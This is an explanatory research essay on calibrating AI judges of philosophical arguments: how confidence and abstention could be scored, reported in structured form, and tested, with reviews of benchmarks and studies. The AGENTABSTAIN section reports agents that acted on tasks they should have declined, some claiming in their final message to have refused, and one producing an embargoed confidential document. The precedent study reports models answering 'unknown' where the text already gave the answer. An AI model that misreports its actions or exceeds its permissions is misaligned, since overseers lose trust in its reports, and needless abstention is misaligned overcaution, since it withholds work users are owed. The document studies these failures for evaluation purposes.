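Suppose a judge rates the critique about freedom and legs at 0.70 and has to state its confidence that this rating is right to within 0.1. If "right" means agreeing with a randomly chosen expert, the confidence should be 0.75, because three of the four experts' ratings are in that range. If it means agreeing with the experts' average, which is 0.63, the confidence should be close to 1. If it means that the critique actually refutes about 70% of the position, nobody can check whether the rating is right.

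Predicting a single expert's rating is the easiest of these to test, because every new rating is a label. But experts make oversights. On the 52 critiques in the discussion test, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. After she double-checked most of them, her ratings were 0.077 from it. A judge trained to predict first ratings would learn to predict those oversights too, and would lose points whenever its prediction reflected something the expert had missed.

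Ratings made after discussion contain fewer slips, and Cooper and colleagues treat the average of these ratings as an approximation to the truth when they estimate how well a judge could do. But at least four experts met for 7 hours to discuss 52 critiques, which is more than half an hour of combined expert time per critique, not counting the rating itself. A group can also settle on a shared mistake, as may have happened with Critique 3 in the Aunt Dahlia case.

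Most users want to know whether the critique succeeds, rather than what experts would say about it. Philosophers disagree about whether the two can differ. If an appeal to intuition is only as good as informed people would find it after careful thought, then the rating experts would give after ideal discussion is the correct one. But if an argument can be bad even though everyone finds it compelling, no amount of agreement can establish that the critique succeeds.

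The LMCA rubric isn't based on any single one of these views. For an uncertain claim, the correctness score is the rater's own credence. For a claim that something is intuitive, the score combines the rater's intuition with a guess about the average person's. If the whole critique is too unclear to assess, the score is 0.5 by convention. A judge trained on these scores learns a mixture of all three kinds of score.

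The average of experts' opinions after they discuss an argument seems the best target for calibration, because it is the closest measurable thing to the truth. But the judge's confidence should then be labeled as a forecast of expert opinion.

An average also hides how much the experts disagree. If a judge rates a critique at q, and the experts' ratings have an average of μ and a variance of σ², the expected squared error against a randomly chosen expert is

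(q − μ)² + σ².

The judge can eliminate the first term by predicting the experts better, but it can't eliminate the second. For the critique about freedom, σ² is about 0.028, so even the ideal rating would typically miss an individual expert's rating by about 0.17. A judge may report low confidence because it predicts that the experts will disagree, or because it predicts that they will agree on a rating it can't work out. A more capable judge would help only in the latter case.

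### Which tests score abstention

None of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index rewards a model for recognising that it doesn't know.

| Test | What the model gives | How the test treats abstention |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | A rating from 0 to 1 | The published prompt has no such option |
| ACCoRD | Probabilities or an order of preference | It measures consistency and gives no credit for declining |
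| DTBench | A choice from a list | It counts only correct choices, so guessing is better |
| Ocampo and colleagues | "A", "B" or "Tie" | A tie is a verdict that the arguments are equally good |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | A preference in each order | They report the abstention rate beside accuracy |

Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing on DTBench at 40%, so a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would lose points. The score excludes the benchmark's questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it favours one theory of rational choice over another, because these have no objectively correct answers.

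Cooper and colleagues also replaced Claude Fable 5's refusals with Opus 5's answers. This is reasonable for measuring ability, especially if the refusals were on safety grounds, but it means the index score can't be used to tell when a model declined to answer.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues come closest, since they report both coverage and the accuracy of the verdicts given. But they don't combine the two figures with a penalty for errors, and the researchers, rather than the judge, decide to abstain on a flipped pair.

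### An experiment on rated arguments

A direct test would use critiques like LMCA's and ask the judge for its rating and its confidence that the rating is within 0.2 of the experts' average after discussion. Four experts would rate about 300 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, then discuss them. Rating them would take 100 to 300 hours, at 5 to 15 minutes per rating. Discussion would take at least another 160 hours at the pace of the earlier test.

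The main measure would be the AUROC of the judge's confidence on critiques where the experts ended up within 0.2 of each other. Expert disagreement is unlikely to explain a wrong verdict on these critiques, so confidence that separates right verdicts from wrong ones has to reflect the judge's own competence. If there were 240 such critiques and the judge got 48 wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.08, which is precise enough to rule out chance. With only the 52 critiques that experts have already discussed, the margin would be nearly 0.2.

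On the remaining critiques, the judge would also predict how far apart the experts ended up. To reflect how serious errors are, the score could apply a penalty of c = 3 to wrong verdicts, and the judge would abstain when its confidence is below 0.75.

Several controls would be needed to interpret the results:

- A constant judge that rates everything at 0.2. Many of LMCA's critiques are weak, and this rating would count as right for any critique that the experts put between 0 and 0.4.
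- A simple program that predicts the judge's errors from the critique's length, topic and authorship. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and that model-written ones are disproportionately weak. If this program does as well as the judge's confidence, the judge may be relying on the same cues.
- Random abstention at the same coverage, which shows what the judge would score if its confidence carried no information.
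- Edited pairs. Some would reverse the right verdict, like the earlier "knows" and "believes" pairs, and others would leave the meaning alone. The judge's rating should change only in the first kind.
- A strict split of the data. All the critiques of one text should go into either the calibration set or the test set, and at least one whole topic should appear only in the test set.
- About 60 extra critiques with an error that a program or a reference book can confirm, such as an invalid inference or a misquoted premise. These would show whether the judge's confidence follows the truth when the experts have missed something.

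The judge's confidence might do well on the full set but no better than chance where the experts agree. It would then mostly reflect which topics are controversial, which is useful to a reader but doesn't help to find the judge's mistakes. If it beat the controls where the experts agree, it would contain some information about the judge's own errors, and a confidence threshold could use that information to decide when the judge should abstain. The held-out topic would show whether this holds for unfamiliar arguments. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that it might not, since their models predicted their own accuracy well only on questions similar to the training data.

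## What the judge should report when it is unsure

When a judge's confidence falls below the threshold, someone still has to decide what to do with the item. "I don't know" alone gives that person very little information. The judge could also report which verdict it leans toward, how strongly, and which step that verdict depends on.

### Four report formats

Suppose a judge has read a critique of a philosophical argument and thinks it probably fails. It could report this in at least four ways.

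| Report | What a reader can do with it | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Look for another opinion | Count abstentions and escalate the item |
| "The critique fails", with a probability of 0.7 | Weigh the verdict against other evidence | Apply any threshold, and test and correct the calibration |
| A rating between 0.1 and 0.5 | See whether the doubt affects the decision | Compare the whole range with a cutoff |
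| Verdict, confidence, reason for doubt, step in question, what would settle it | Check one step first | Choose where to send the item, depending on the reason |

A judge that reports only "I don't know" hides which way it leans. The report also doesn't show which of the four reasons for not knowing applies, so nobody can tell whether to search for a missing fact, ask the writer or find a better judge. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of phrase that models use to abstain: statements that the model can't help, objections to the question, several views with no choice between them, cautious disclaimers, and admissions that the model lacks the knowledge. An unsure judge should mean only the last, but a program that searches for words like "can't" could easily confuse it with the others. It is safer to give the judge a separate field with a fixed set of allowed values.

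A probability lets each user apply their own threshold. If the judge reports a confidence of 0.7, a user who sets the penalty for errors at c = 1 would accept the verdict, and one who sets it at c = 3 would not. But the number doesn't show which part of the critique the judge is unsure about, so an expert who takes over has to assess all of it.

A range shows whether a rating of 0.5 is a hedge, because an unsure judge can report 0.1 to 0.9 instead of 0.45 to 0.55. It can also show that the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If a filter keeps only critiques rated above 0.6, it can drop one rated 0.1 to 0.5 without further review.

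A judge could always be right by answering "0 to 1", so a score for ranges has to penalise width. One standard score, for ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, is

width + 10 × distance by which the true value falls outside.

Lower scores are better. If we take the experts' average as the true value, a range of 0 to 1 always scores 1.0, and a range of 0 to 0.2 scores 0.2 if it contains that average. If Opus 4 had given Critique 1 a range of 0.8 to 1.0, it would have scored about 8, because the experts' average was 0.02.

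The structured report is the only one of the four that a program can use to route the item. Its weakness is that the judge writes its own reasons. We can use labels to check whether a confidence of 0.7 is accurate, but checking whether the stated reason is the real one is much harder. Liu, Peng and colleagues also found that models seem to avoid giving lack of competence as the reason.

### What developers ask of their models

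OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The current version followed on October 29 and reorganised the document around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

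The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking implies up to two thresholds, whose positions depend on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −1 and −3. If an answer has probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 4p − 3 on average and a hedged one 1.6p − 1. The model should decline to answer when p is below about 0.63, hedge up to about 0.83, and answer confidently above that. If a hedged wrong answer were worth −2 instead of −1, hedging would never be the best choice. Hedging is therefore worthwhile only if it makes an error much less harmful, which it can't do when a program uses the verdict and ignores the hedge.

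The 2025 version also included an example about a difficult mathematics problem. OpenAI classed both a confident wrong solution and the reply "This question is too hard for me" as violations. It classed two other responses as having only minor issues. In one, the model tried two approaches and then admitted failure. In the other, it gave a flawed solution but named an assumption it wasn't sure about. This last response is close to a structured report, because it shows the reader which step to check.

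By default, models were to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think", and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. That may suit conversation, but anyone who wants a number from a judge should ask for one.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole, using 596 prompts. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. An automated judge rated each response from 1 to 7 five times, and the response passed if the median was 6 or 7. Ratings of 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and of 1, 2, 6, 7, 7 would both pass, although the second set suggests serious doubt. Reporting the spread as well would require no extra ratings.

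Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a standard for each claim rather than ranking outcomes. Under this standard, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. A judge that adds the same caveat to every verdict also falls short of this standard, because it understates its confidence in the clear cases.

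### How people respond to expressed doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

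That improvement depends on the internal confidence being informative, so better wording wouldn't protect readers from a judge's blind spots.

Stating doubt can also change how people use an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

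This gives a judge some reason to write "I could not confirm step 2" rather than "this is debatable", though the study doesn't firmly establish that the two wordings differ. The first wording is also more informative because it attributes the doubt to the judge rather than the subject. Neither study tested experts reviewing arguments, who might rely less on the wording and more on the reasons.

### Abstaining with a reason

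*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested structured abstention in an assistant for online merchants. A large coordinator model reads each request and passes it to a smaller model that specialises in one job, such as building lists of customers. The smaller models often answered requests they couldn't handle. For example, a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, but the system had no filters for gender or age. The small model instead searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant told the merchant that it had found none.

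The researchers trained the small models to return a category and a short reason in such cases. The categories were an ambiguous request, missing input, an unsupported function, and a request meant for a different model. For the request about men between 30 and 50, the small model now returns the unsupported function category and gives the unavailable filters as the reason. The coordinator can then relay this to the merchant and suggest filtering by location or purchases.

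The researchers found training examples by having four automated judges label real requests, and kept an abstention label only if all four chose the same category. On requests with human labels, this consensus had a precision of 96.2%, compared with 90.5% for the best single judge, but cost about 20 times as much.

On a test set of 4,000 requests, the share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Listing the categories in the prompt, without any training, raised it only to 70.5%. Most of the gain came from customer lists, where about 24% of requests seemed to call for abstention. Results barely changed for business statistics, where fewer than 2% did. On 2,000 requests from June 2026, human experts rated 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% of the old system's.

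When the trained models abstained, they were right 93% of the time, but they abstained on only 70% of the requests they should have declined, so the coordinator got no warning about the other 30%. Xie and colleagues also didn't compare their method with refusing without giving reasons, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the reasons and how much from abstaining.

None of the four categories covers a request that the model supports and understands but can't work out. A judge of arguments would need a category for that.

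### Agents that should decline to act

An AI agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, can report that it abstained when it didn't. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent passed a pair only by getting both right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

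The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Stronger models have come out since the study.

The researchers also compared what each agent did with what it reported. The table covers the tasks that the agents should have declined.

| What the agent did | Its final message | Share of runs |
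|---|---|---|
| Held back | Refused or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Held back | Did neither | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Did neither | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | Claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

If a judge leaves the verdict blank without explanation, the user may not be able to tell an abstention from a crash. If it writes that it can't assess a critique but enters 0.9 as the score, a program will use the 0.9. A simple check can reject any report that contains both an abstention and a final score.

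Agents also often had the information they needed. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced its contents anyway. Similarly, the judge in the coffee-brand audit noted suspected bugs, but they did not affect the pass/fail result.

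The agents were no more careful when an error could do more damage. They correctly declined 58.5% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. If judges behave similarly, users can't rely on them to raise their threshold when the stakes are high. It would be better for the judge to report its confidence and let a program apply the user's threshold, c/(1 + c).

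### The cost of abstaining too often

A judge can also abstain when the text it is given contains the answer. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled an earlier case. They asked the models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "true". The table gives the two best models' results and their total scores if a right answer earns 1 point, "unknown" 0 and a wrong answer −c.

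| Model | Right | "Unknown" | Wrong | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 131 | 5 | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 178 | 3 | 55 | 178 | 123 | 13 |

Gemini's caution is worthwhile only if c is above about 1.6. Even at c = 3, GPT-5 would score higher if the penalty for each "unknown" were more than about 0.56 points. The burden on the user could easily justify a penalty that large if someone then has to read the opinion. The opinions in the study averaged 19,368 words, so reading 131 of them, about 2.5 million words, would take roughly 170 hours at 250 words a minute.

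Many of these abstentions were unnecessary. When the researchers gave Gemini the same texts and asked which case had been overruled, it answered correctly for 173 of the 236 pairs. It later answered "true" for 100 pairs and "false" for 5, so it must have answered "unknown" for at least 68 of the pairs where it had named the right case.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the models set their threshold for certainty too high. That seems right for Gemini, but the correct answer was always "true", so the test can't show how many false claims a model with a lower threshold would have confirmed. The researchers also asked the reverse question, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. Both models answered all of these correctly, but they could have done so from the dates alone.

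If Gemini had given a structured report quoting the passage it was unsure about, a lawyer could probably have settled many of its unnecessary abstentions in a minute or two. GPT-5's 55 wrong answers are harder to deal with, because a plain "false" gives the lawyer no reason to look again.

### A structured report on Critique 1

Opus 4 expressed no doubt about Critique 1, so it would probably have left a "reason for doubt" field empty. Asking which step the verdict depends on most is better, because a judge can answer that even when it is certain. Opus 4 had already identified that step when it wrote that the critique would be fatal if Premise 1 contained an "ought".

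A system built around Opus 4 could have produced the report below. The example assumes that Opus 4 stated a confidence of 0.95 and had the same record as Judge B on reports of moral beliefs, and that the user set c = 3, which makes the threshold 0.75.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative rating | 0.9 | The judge |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | The judge |
| Type of argument | A premise reports someone's moral belief | The judge |
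| Deciding step | The critique succeeds only if Premise 1 itself makes a moral claim | The judge |
| What would settle it | Whether someone can accept Premise 1 and still deny that Bertie ought to marry Madeline | The judge |
| Past record on this type | 65 of 100 verdicts right | Outside records |
| Adjusted confidence | 0.65 | Outside records |
| Reason for doubt | The judge may lack competence on this type of argument | Outside records |
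| Final verdict | None, because 0.65 is below 0.75 | A program that applies the user's threshold |
| Next step | Send to an expert, or to a judge with a better record on this type | A program that uses the outside records |

An expert could see in a few seconds that the answer to the question under "what would settle it" is yes, so the critique fails. Opus 4 might also have noticed its mistake if it had been required to write out and answer this question, though it might have repeated it.

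The expert should rate the critique before seeing the tentative 0.9, which could otherwise influence the rating.

The deciding step is worth including even when the judge gives a verdict. With c = 1, the threshold would be 0.5 and the program would have released the 0.9, but a reader who saw the deciding step could still have caught the error. One sentence is enough, because Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that longer explanations could make readers trust the verdict more than they should.

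The judge shouldn't fill in its own past record. Unless someone gives it the figures, it has no access to its earlier verdicts or to the experts' labels, so any number it wrote would be a guess. The record should also include the number of labelled verdicts. With 65 right out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 55% to 74%, which is entirely below the threshold. With 13 right out of 20, the same share, the interval runs from about 41% to 85%, so the user would need more labels to be sure that the judge should abstain on this type of argument.
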